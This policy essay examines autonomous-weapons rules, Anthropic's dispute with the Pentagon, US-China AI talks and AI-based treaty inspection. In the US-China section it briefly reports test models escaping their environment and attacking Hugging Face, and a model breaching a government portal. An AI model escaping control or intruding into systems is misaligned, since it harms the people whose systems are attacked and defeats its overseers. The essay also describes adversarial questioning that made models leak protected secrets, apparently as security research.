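The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds is autonomous, while a missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous. The directive permits both. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

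Most new autonomous weapons must pass two senior reviews. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design before formal development, and a similar group must approve the finished weapon before troops receive it. Lawyers check that it complies with the law of war, and engineers have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

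Much of this concerns obedience. The directive's main purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. But misalignment is only one possible cause of these, and the directive also lists jamming, decoys, coding errors and human error. An intent-aligned weapon would try to hit only what its commander wanted, but it could still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The table therefore separates obedience from accuracy.

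| What the directive requires | Would an obedient but error-prone AI meet it? | Would an obedient and accurate AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the intended time and area, or stop and ask | Mostly | Yes |
| Work against an enemy who jams, hides and deceives | No | Yes |
| Resist interference by unauthorised people | No | Only with separate security |
| Let trained operators understand it and switch it off | Partly | Partly |
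| Comply with the law of war | No | Only if its orders are lawful |
| Allow appropriate human judgment | Disputed | Disputed |

The last row is disputed because the directive doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate. The phrase dates from the original 2012 version. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of that version, called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 revision missed a chance to clarify its meaning. Officials can allow more autonomy as weapons improve if a commander exercises enough judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon, but not if a person has to decide on every attack.

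Some members of Congress want the stricter meaning. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 on humans in military decisions concerns the same issue. Even a perfectly reliable weapon would not satisfy such a demand, because a person should be responsible for killing under the stricter meaning.

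### Where the rule does not apply

The directive makes exceptions where waiting for a person could be fatal. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and drones do not need the senior reviews if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The Patriot air-defence system shows that armies will keep such weapons after serious failures. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Patriot stayed in service because the missiles it is built to stop are also deadly.

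In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for any autonomous weapon. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a weapon that skipped the reviews would still formally need tests. Congress evidently wanted to monitor the use of this power. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* under the title "Notification of waivers".

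Outsiders can't easily tell how often the reviews stop or delay anything. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Horowitz also said that the directive does not cover early research, which is where many of the most advanced projects were at the time.

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system. An AI that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to an officer may therefore escape the senior reviews, even if the officer has only seconds to check its work. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions a recent Pentagon push to use AI in large operations, such as those in Venezuela and Iran. Unreliability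 has not kept AI out of these supporting roles in war, because people can review its output before anyone fires.

### Anthropic's refusal

By early 2026, Claude had supporting roles of this kind throughout the defense department, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and asked Anthropic to drop both exclusions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

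His main argument about weapons was that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partially autonomous ones used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make AI more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

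Amodei also objected that fully autonomous weapons need proper oversight and guardrails, and that these did not exist. Without them, he wrote, nobody could count on the weapons to show the critical judgment of professional troops. Better AI might supply some of that judgment, but governments would still have to create the oversight, including deciding who may release the weapons and who is responsible for what they do.

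Amodei objected to surveillance because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Greater reliability would not resolve this objection, since a more accurate and obedient AI would do this better and so increase the danger. In a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, he again based the refusal on reliability for weapons and on fundamental rights for surveillance. If reliability improved enough, Anthropic would probably drop much of its resistance to autonomous weapons but none of its resistance to mass surveillance.

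### The government's position

According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to drop the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. He pointed out that the label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied Claude was essential to it. The department did not back down. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the department's actions against Anthropic in February and March as unprecedented for a prominent American technology firm. Anthropic planned to challenge the penalties in court.

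On 5 June President Trump made the department's side of the argument general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not name Anthropic, but it requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions lasting up to a year. The stated reason for barring interference is to protect American troops. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier who can switch off its equipment in a war, but that doesn't answer Amodei's claim that the equipment is not ready.

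The memorandum agrees with Amodei that military AI should be reliable. It also says that AI must be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to intent alignment. The White House wants agencies to prioritise research on steerability and control, and in the same document orders them to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It apparently sees no conflict between these aims, and expects the military to use AI more if it is controllable.

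The dispute was therefore largely about who decides when AI is good enough. The dispute does not prove that the department was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon, since a customer can demand a right without planning to use it. Amodei wrote that, as far as he knew, the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous weapons". Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the different categories.

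### More drones and fewer testers

The June memorandum also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the department did not appear to have published a new version. Meanwhile, it was moving quickly on the weapons themselves. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots in every service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to the command.

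The reason officials emphasised was slow procurement. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued guidance in November to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. Many military drones still have human pilots, so these plans are weak evidence about trust in AI. But if slow procurement is the main obstacle, solving alignment would not remove it.

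The department has also weakened the office that checks whether weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing and judges whether the weapons the office oversees meet them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30, according to Military Times (2026). He expected this to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more effective. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, and its staff warned that the services could use fast tracks like this to avoid tests required by law.

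The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the cuts limit "the depth and breadth of oversight" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). In October the GAO also reported that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The projects the GAO surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

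The cuts suggest that the department's leaders worry more about delay than about undiscovered faults. But the cuts covered weapons of every kind, so they do not prove that the department has fielded a dangerous autonomous one. The June memorandum gives one reason to worry about delay, which is that America's competitors are developing and using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum offers no evidence for this claim, but officials who believe it will think that waiting for reliable AI is dangerous too.

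### A soldier's case for human judgment

Some soldiers distrust AI for reasons they do not expect engineers to fix. In August 2009 Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

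In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) says an AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistaken shooting. He still opposes letting AI make the decision in close ground combat. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that telling these apart takes judgment, which more data and computing power will not provide.

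His own story weakens this argument, because an experienced officer with good information and elite troops made the wrong call. Tests can show whether AI reads such a scene better than a tired platoon leader, and the results may change as AI improves. His stronger point is about responsibility. He told his commander immediately that the decision had been his. An AI can't take responsibility in that way, however accurate it is, so people who care most about responsibility will want a human to decide even after the technical problem is solved.

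### Reliability and urgent need

Distrust could keep armies from using AI until it becomes reliable, or urgent need could make them use it anyway. Both can be true, because need determines how much reliability an army insists on. The directive allows for this, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

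Suppose an army counts each strike on the wrong target as a loss of 20. It values each correct strike at 1 in peacetime or a minor conflict and at 5 in a desperate war. The table shows the expected value of each strike by an autonomous weapon.

| Accuracy | Minor conflict | Desperate war |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.1, so the army holds back | 2.5, so the army uses it |
| 99% | 0.8, so the army uses it | 4.75, so the army uses it |

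The army requires about 95% accuracy in the minor conflict but only 80% in the desperate war. Improving the weapon from 90% to 99% speeds deployment in the minor conflict. In the desperate war, the army was already using the weapon, and the improvement prevents nine out of ten mistakes. The army resembles the cautious firms in the earlier models when the conflict is minor, and the reckless firms when the war is desperate.

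The American evidence fits this fairly well. Defensive weapons that have to react within seconds get exceptions and stay in service after fatal errors. Kennedy's administration sent nuclear warheads to allied forces before their locks were ready because it felt it could not wait. Where the need is less pressing, distrust seems to be a stronger restraint, and Anthropic's refusal shows that distrust can hold back a supplier even when the customer is impatient. Reliable AI would probably speed up the use of autonomous weapons more in countries that are at peace or fighting far from home than in a country fighting for survival.

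More use need not mean more accidents. If the share of strikes that hit the wrong target falls from 10% to 1%, the total number of mistakes falls unless the army makes at least ten times as many strikes. Fewer mistakes would also mean fewer chances for an accident to start or widen a war. In June 2026, Senator Gallego's office published questions to Hegseth about how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might deliberately cause accidents with autonomous weapons so that allies would deny American forces their bases and airspace. A weapon that is hard to fool would reduce both dangers.

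Weapons that follow orders do not prevent a war that leaders start on purpose. Leaders who trust their weapons and risk fewer of their own soldiers may be more willing to order an attack. Two armies whose weapons all follow orders could also escalate a crisis by accident, if the orders are to return fire faster than any commander can intervene.

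## Loss of control as common ground between the United States and China

The United States and China are the main rivals in AI, but an AI that escaped human control would endanger both. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts see this as a shared threat, although they disagree about how likely it is. If fear of losing control is what brings the two governments together, solving intent alignment could remove the basis for an agreement along with the danger. A fairly direct test is to ask, for each item on the agenda of the talks since 2024, whether the two sides would still want it if AI always obeyed its operators.

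### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them in California. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

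Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include it. The commitment had no verification mechanism, and the two countries probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to be planning to let a computer make that decision.

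Donald Trump met Xi three times in 2026, starting with a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. They also agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

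The protocol is about misuse, so the two governments would need it even if nobody feared misaligned AI. The timing fits this reading. Anthropic had recently withheld Claude Mythos Preview because hackers could use it, and OpenAI's test models escaped and attacked Hugging Face only later, in July.

Specialists disagreed about how much the Beijing meeting had achieved. An assessment from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and credited the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to the subject. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

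### The September agreement

Xi made a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called these discussions the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

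At the end of the visit, the governments announced two commitments on AI:

- They would hold a continuing dialogue to exchange views on its risks and benefits.
- They would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange in November. The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese version still used "AI". Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, the American name does not mean the dialogue is specifically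 about AI far more capable than humans.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The dialogue does not appear to have met again by early December. On 10 November, Bessent described it as something the two countries were still setting up (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). A week later, neither government had announced a date for the November exchange (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). No public report of a separate session followed. The governments could count the presidents' meeting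 that month, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, but that would be generous because the two leaders had many other things to discuss.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for about an hour, on subjects including farm exports, Iran and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

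BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it did not list any. It also reported that Trump told the press he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it. The report is weak evidence of a commitment because Bessent and Chinese state media did not use the phrase "minimum guardrails" in their accounts of the meeting.

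Bessent gave more detail about military AI in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways. One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". The other was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

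The broad and narrow versions would have very different effects. Suppose an American ship uses an automatic system to shoot down incoming drones. The broad version would require a person to be involved each time the system chose a target, and might forbid many weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows. The narrow version would allow the ship's system and forbid only something like an AI starting an invasion. No general has publicly asked for an AI to do that. The narrow version is probably closer to what the United States would accept.

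China has not clearly confirmed either version. In the official Chinese account of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for cooperation against AI's security risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement is therefore less firm than the 2024 statement, which was narrower but appeared in both countries' accounts.

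### What each government says it fears

Chinese officials now speak about losing control of AI more openly than the Trump administration does. Standing beside Trump at the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

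The essay is probably better evidence of real concern than Xi's remarks in Washington, because party officials read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. But it was about global AI governance, in which China wants a leading role. It doesn't show that Chinese leaders would give up any progress in AI to reduce the danger.

Xi's phrase is also ambiguous about which people should control AI. An AI that faithfully served either a Chinese or an American general would be under human control. If Xi means only that people should be able to direct AI, solving intent alignment would give him most of what he has asked for, but it would not address any worry he has about who directs it.

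Bessent's fears are broader and less dramatic. In his speech of 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences. Two months earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

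Trump has shown little public interest in international limits on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, hours before Xi's remarks about human control, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). His government agreed to the incident channel the next day, and he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies the following week. He therefore opposed limits more firmly in his statements than in his actions, but neither agreement limits how fast anyone can develop AI.

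The two governments thus share language about AI risk more than they share a specific fear. American officials talk mostly about rivals, criminals and misunderstandings. Chinese officials also talk about loss of control, and they complain that American export controls hold their companies back.

### Which items depend on misaligned AI

The table sorts the agenda items by what would happen to each if intent alignment were solved in both countries. The last row shows an item that is not on the agenda but that many people who fear losing control would most like to add.

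| Item | Status in early December 2026 | If AI reliably obeyed its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models | Announced in May 2026 | Still needed, perhaps more than before |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026, with few details | Still needed for hacking and misread operations |
| Better military crisis communications | Agreed in September 2026 | Still needed |
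| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent | Needed for dangerous skills, much less for misalignment |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Affirmed in November 2024 | Still needed |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Described by Bessent in November 2026 | Still needed, but with one less argument for it |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi's stated aim | Largely achieved |
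| Limiting the speed of AI development | Neither government has proposed it | Loses much of its support |

The nuclear commitment would survive a solution to intent alignment because an obedient AI can still act on bad information. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An obedient AI ordered to retaliate against any detected attack might have started a war by following that order.

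Misuse would also remain a shared problem, and it would become more serious if reliable AI made criminals and terrorists more capable. But the two countries favour different remedies. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help his company defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models, so it used an open Chinese one. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new international AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. This dispute would make it harder to agree on controls over access to powerful models.

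In one respect, the United States and China can agree about loss of control more easily than about misuse or military AI, because neither government wants an AI that obeys nobody. On misuse, they are divided over open models, and on military AI, they are divided over whose forces would benefit. Solving intent alignment would therefore leave most of the agenda in place but remove the danger on which their interests conflict least.

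Solving alignment would matter most for agreements that require large sacrifices. Suppose a limit on the speed of AI development would set each country back 10 units in advantage and wealth, but reduce its expected harm from misalignment by 12 and from misuse by 3. Both countries would gain 5 by accepting it. Suppose also that an incident channel would set each country back 1, but prevent 2 in harm from misalignment and 2 from other causes, so both would gain 3. If alignment were solved, the speed limit would be worth 3 − 10 = −7 to each country and neither would want it, while the channel would still be worth 2 − 1 = 1.

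So far, the two governments have agreed only to measures like the channel, and an alignment breakthrough would take away relatively little of what these provide. The larger loss would be the chance of a future agreement to slow down. Losing that chance would be harmful only if a faster race made war or some other remaining danger more likely.

Fear of losing control may also help the smaller items by drawing presidents' attention. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. Without that concern, officials might still want an incident channel but find it harder to get summit time for it. The May talks are some evidence against this, since they took up misuse before the summer's most alarming incidents.

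Solving intent alignment would also create common ground. If only one country had a reliable alignment method, the other would be more likely to lose control of its AI, which would harm both. Both would therefore have a reason to share the method, as nuclear powers did with weapon locks. But the United States was reluctant to give China even those locks, and an alignment method would make the recipient's AI more useful as well as safer.

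### Alerts when AI is obedient

The incident channel shows how solving alignment could make some signals harder to interpret. Suppose an AI built in one country breaks into a power grid in the other. If AI sometimes escapes control, the developer's government can plausibly say that nobody ordered the attack. If AI always obeys its operators, somebody must have told it to break in or given it a task that led there by mistake. It would still be unclear whether that person was a criminal, a careless user or an intelligence officer.

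In a hypothetical set of 100 such intrusions, misaligned AI causes 60, criminals cause 30 and the rival government deliberately causes 10. Solving alignment would prevent the 60 caused by misaligned AI but not the other 40.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 40 |
| Ordered by the rival government | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that any one of them was deliberate | 10% | 25% |

If the victim retaliates whenever it sees more than a 20% chance that an intrusion was deliberate, it never retaliates before the breakthrough and always retaliates afterwards. It then retaliates against 30 criminal intrusions by mistake, even though intrusions have fallen by more than half. A channel that convincingly explained 20 of those 30 cases would reduce the mistakes to 10. In practice, governments usually investigate before they retaliate, and a guilty government could use the channel to blame criminals.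 Still, the example gives both countries a reason to keep the channel after alignment is solved, and to invest in finding out who gave an AI its orders.

### An incident channel without a threshold

The channel's usefulness depends on rules that the two governments have not published. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Both questions were still open in mid-November. EconoTimes added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

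An OpenAI model breached the Australian Medicare portal, and Australia's government did not hear about it for months. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing about an intrusion it did not know about. For a fast channel between governments to work, companies also need to report intrusions quickly to their own government.

A reporting threshold low enough to cover every case in which a model left its test environment would make countries reveal a lot about their unreleased systems, and might bury serious warnings among trivial ones. But if countries had to report only attacks that caused deaths, the warning would come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical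 failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that do not expose sensitive details, but warned that distrust could hinder even these.

### Chip controls before the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Xi had asked for looser chip controls in September, as one of his main requests. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few.

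A government can fear both an escaped AI and a rival's obedient one, so export controls do not prove that American officials are insincere about shared risks. But what the United States did first is some evidence of its priorities. It tightened the chip controls it already had while the incident channel still had no public rules. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

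In May he had also claimed that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators instead thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, especially after China had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. If either account is right, the talks depend more on who is ahead than on whether AI is aligned.

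### Trade diplomacy or early arms control

Sceptics can point out that the AI dialogue began inside trade negotiations. The main negotiators were a treasury secretary and a vice premier who handles trade, and China's commerce ministry expected follow-up work to continue through the same consultations. The countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on stable relations in May as an attempt to extend the truce, buy time, and head off new tariffs and export controls. Friendly talks about AI could serve all these purposes even if neither side expected them to make AI safer.

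The talks can also improve a government's image and provide intelligence. Roytburg observed that Xi's language about human control closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, which let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. Former American officials quoted by Chow valued the talks partly for the insight they could give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Either government could have these motives without fearing misaligned AI. To the extent that the sceptics are right and the talks depend little on that fear, an alignment breakthrough would damage them less.

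Defenders of the talks can reply that nuclear arms control also began with weak channels. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between their capitals, but the agreement limited no weapons. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, a close parallel to the AI incident channel. They first agreed to limit long-range missiles the following year.

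This history is encouraging because it suggests that governments could still cooperate if intent alignment made AI obedient. Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own, yet two hostile governments cooperated over them because both feared war, accidents and unauthorised use.

But the first limits came almost nine years after the hotline, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s. AI companies may build several generations of models in one year. The Americans and Soviets had also just been through a crisis that could have killed millions of people. The AI incidents of 2026 caused much less harm, so Trump and Xi are under no comparable pressure to move from a channel to limits.

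The two countries also have a poor record of answering each other's calls in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI alert would be useless if it went unanswered in the same way. The September promise to improve military crisis communications at least addresses this problem, which exists whether or not AI is aligned. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Naming the officials who must answer an alert, and the incidents that require one, would not weaken either country's position in the AI race.

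## Controllable AI as an inspector and enforcer of agreements

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing relies on each government to report honestly. A limit on AI development would need stronger checks, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that extreme shared risks have led rivals to cooperate before, but that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

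Human inspectors could look for violations, but they would also see commercial and military secrets. An AI that reliably followed its instructions could read the secrets, answer one agreed question and then forget everything else. Solving intent alignment would remove the fear of losing control, but it would also give rivals a new way to restrain each other. This is the main counterargument to the claim that obedient AI would make races worse.

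### From oracles to treaty bots

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Its operators could limit its answers to yes or no, and reset it after each one so that it had no reason to influence the next question. They could also build several oracles with slightly different code, prevent them from communicating, and trust an answer only if all of them gave it. Bostrom proposed these precautions to stop an AI from manipulating people, but they would also suit an AI inspector, which should reveal as little as possible about what it has read.

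Bostrom warns that an oracle gives enormous power to whoever controls it, and so does a "genie", an AI that carries out commands. A "sovereign" pursues a standing goal without waiting for orders, and its designers could make it favour nobody and resist attempts to change its goal. Solving intent alignment would give each country better genies, but an AI that enforced a treaty between countries would have to be more like a sovereign.

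In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply similar ideas to relations between states. They suggest that countries could build "treaty bots", third-party AIs that verifiably enforce an agreement. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, for example, but a ban is very hard to verify. AI could also help countries reach agreements, because developers can make it forget. Two AI delegates could compare the strictest limits that their governments would secretly accept, report one that suits both, and forget everything else.

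### How an inspection could work

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using an AI model as a go-between for parties who do not trust each other. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data unsafely, but the company wants to keep its code secret. The model reads the code and can answer only yes or no.

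The same method could help enforce a treaty. Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI with more than a certain amount of computing power. An inspection might have five steps:

1. Both governments choose a model and examine it. They fix the exact wording of its question, such as whether a data centre's records show a training run above the limit, and decide which records it may read.
2. They install the model on a sealed computer. The country under inspection encrypts its records, and only the sealed computer can decrypt them.
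3. The computer's hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it. Both governments check that it matches the model and question they agreed on.
4. The model reads the records and answers. A separate filter lets only a yes or a no leave the computer, and both governments receive the answer.
5. The operators erase the memory and switch off the power, so that the model cannot carry secrets into the next inspection.

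A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 such answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of questions. The time the model takes to answer could reveal information too, so the computer should release every answer after the same delay.

Shumailov and colleagues also describe a thought experiment with a stricter version, in which a manufacturer builds the model permanently into a chip. The parties would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and would enclose it in metal to block radio signals. A suspicious government might find this more convincing than a digital signature.

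### What researchers have built

Shumailov and colleagues ran a small test of whether a model could do the necessary reasoning. They generated 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, coloured the points, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to confirm that no two connected points had the same colour. The model was right 35% of the time. It approved only 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of the colourings it approved were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about nine in ten of the wrong colourings, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A treaty inspector with the same error rates would catch most cheaters but also accuse most honest countries.

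Models have improved a lot since then, so the score is weak evidence of what an inspector could do now. Even at the time, models did better when they wrote a program to check the colouring than when they judged it themselves. An inspector could likewise write programs to check numerical records, and use its own judgement only for documents and code.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe what they believe is the first working system of this kind. They ran three small open models inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory other software cannot read. A model could still reveal secrets in its answers. In a test with private documents, hostile questions made two of the models give away protected details every time, and the third 59% of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such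 questions and added another AI to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. This cut the leak rate to between 1% and 3%, and the models answered ordinary questions almost as well as before.

The system was also reasonably fast. A model took two or three seconds to answer, and the check for leaks added about nine more. Methods that rely entirely on encryption can take several minutes to produce a single word.

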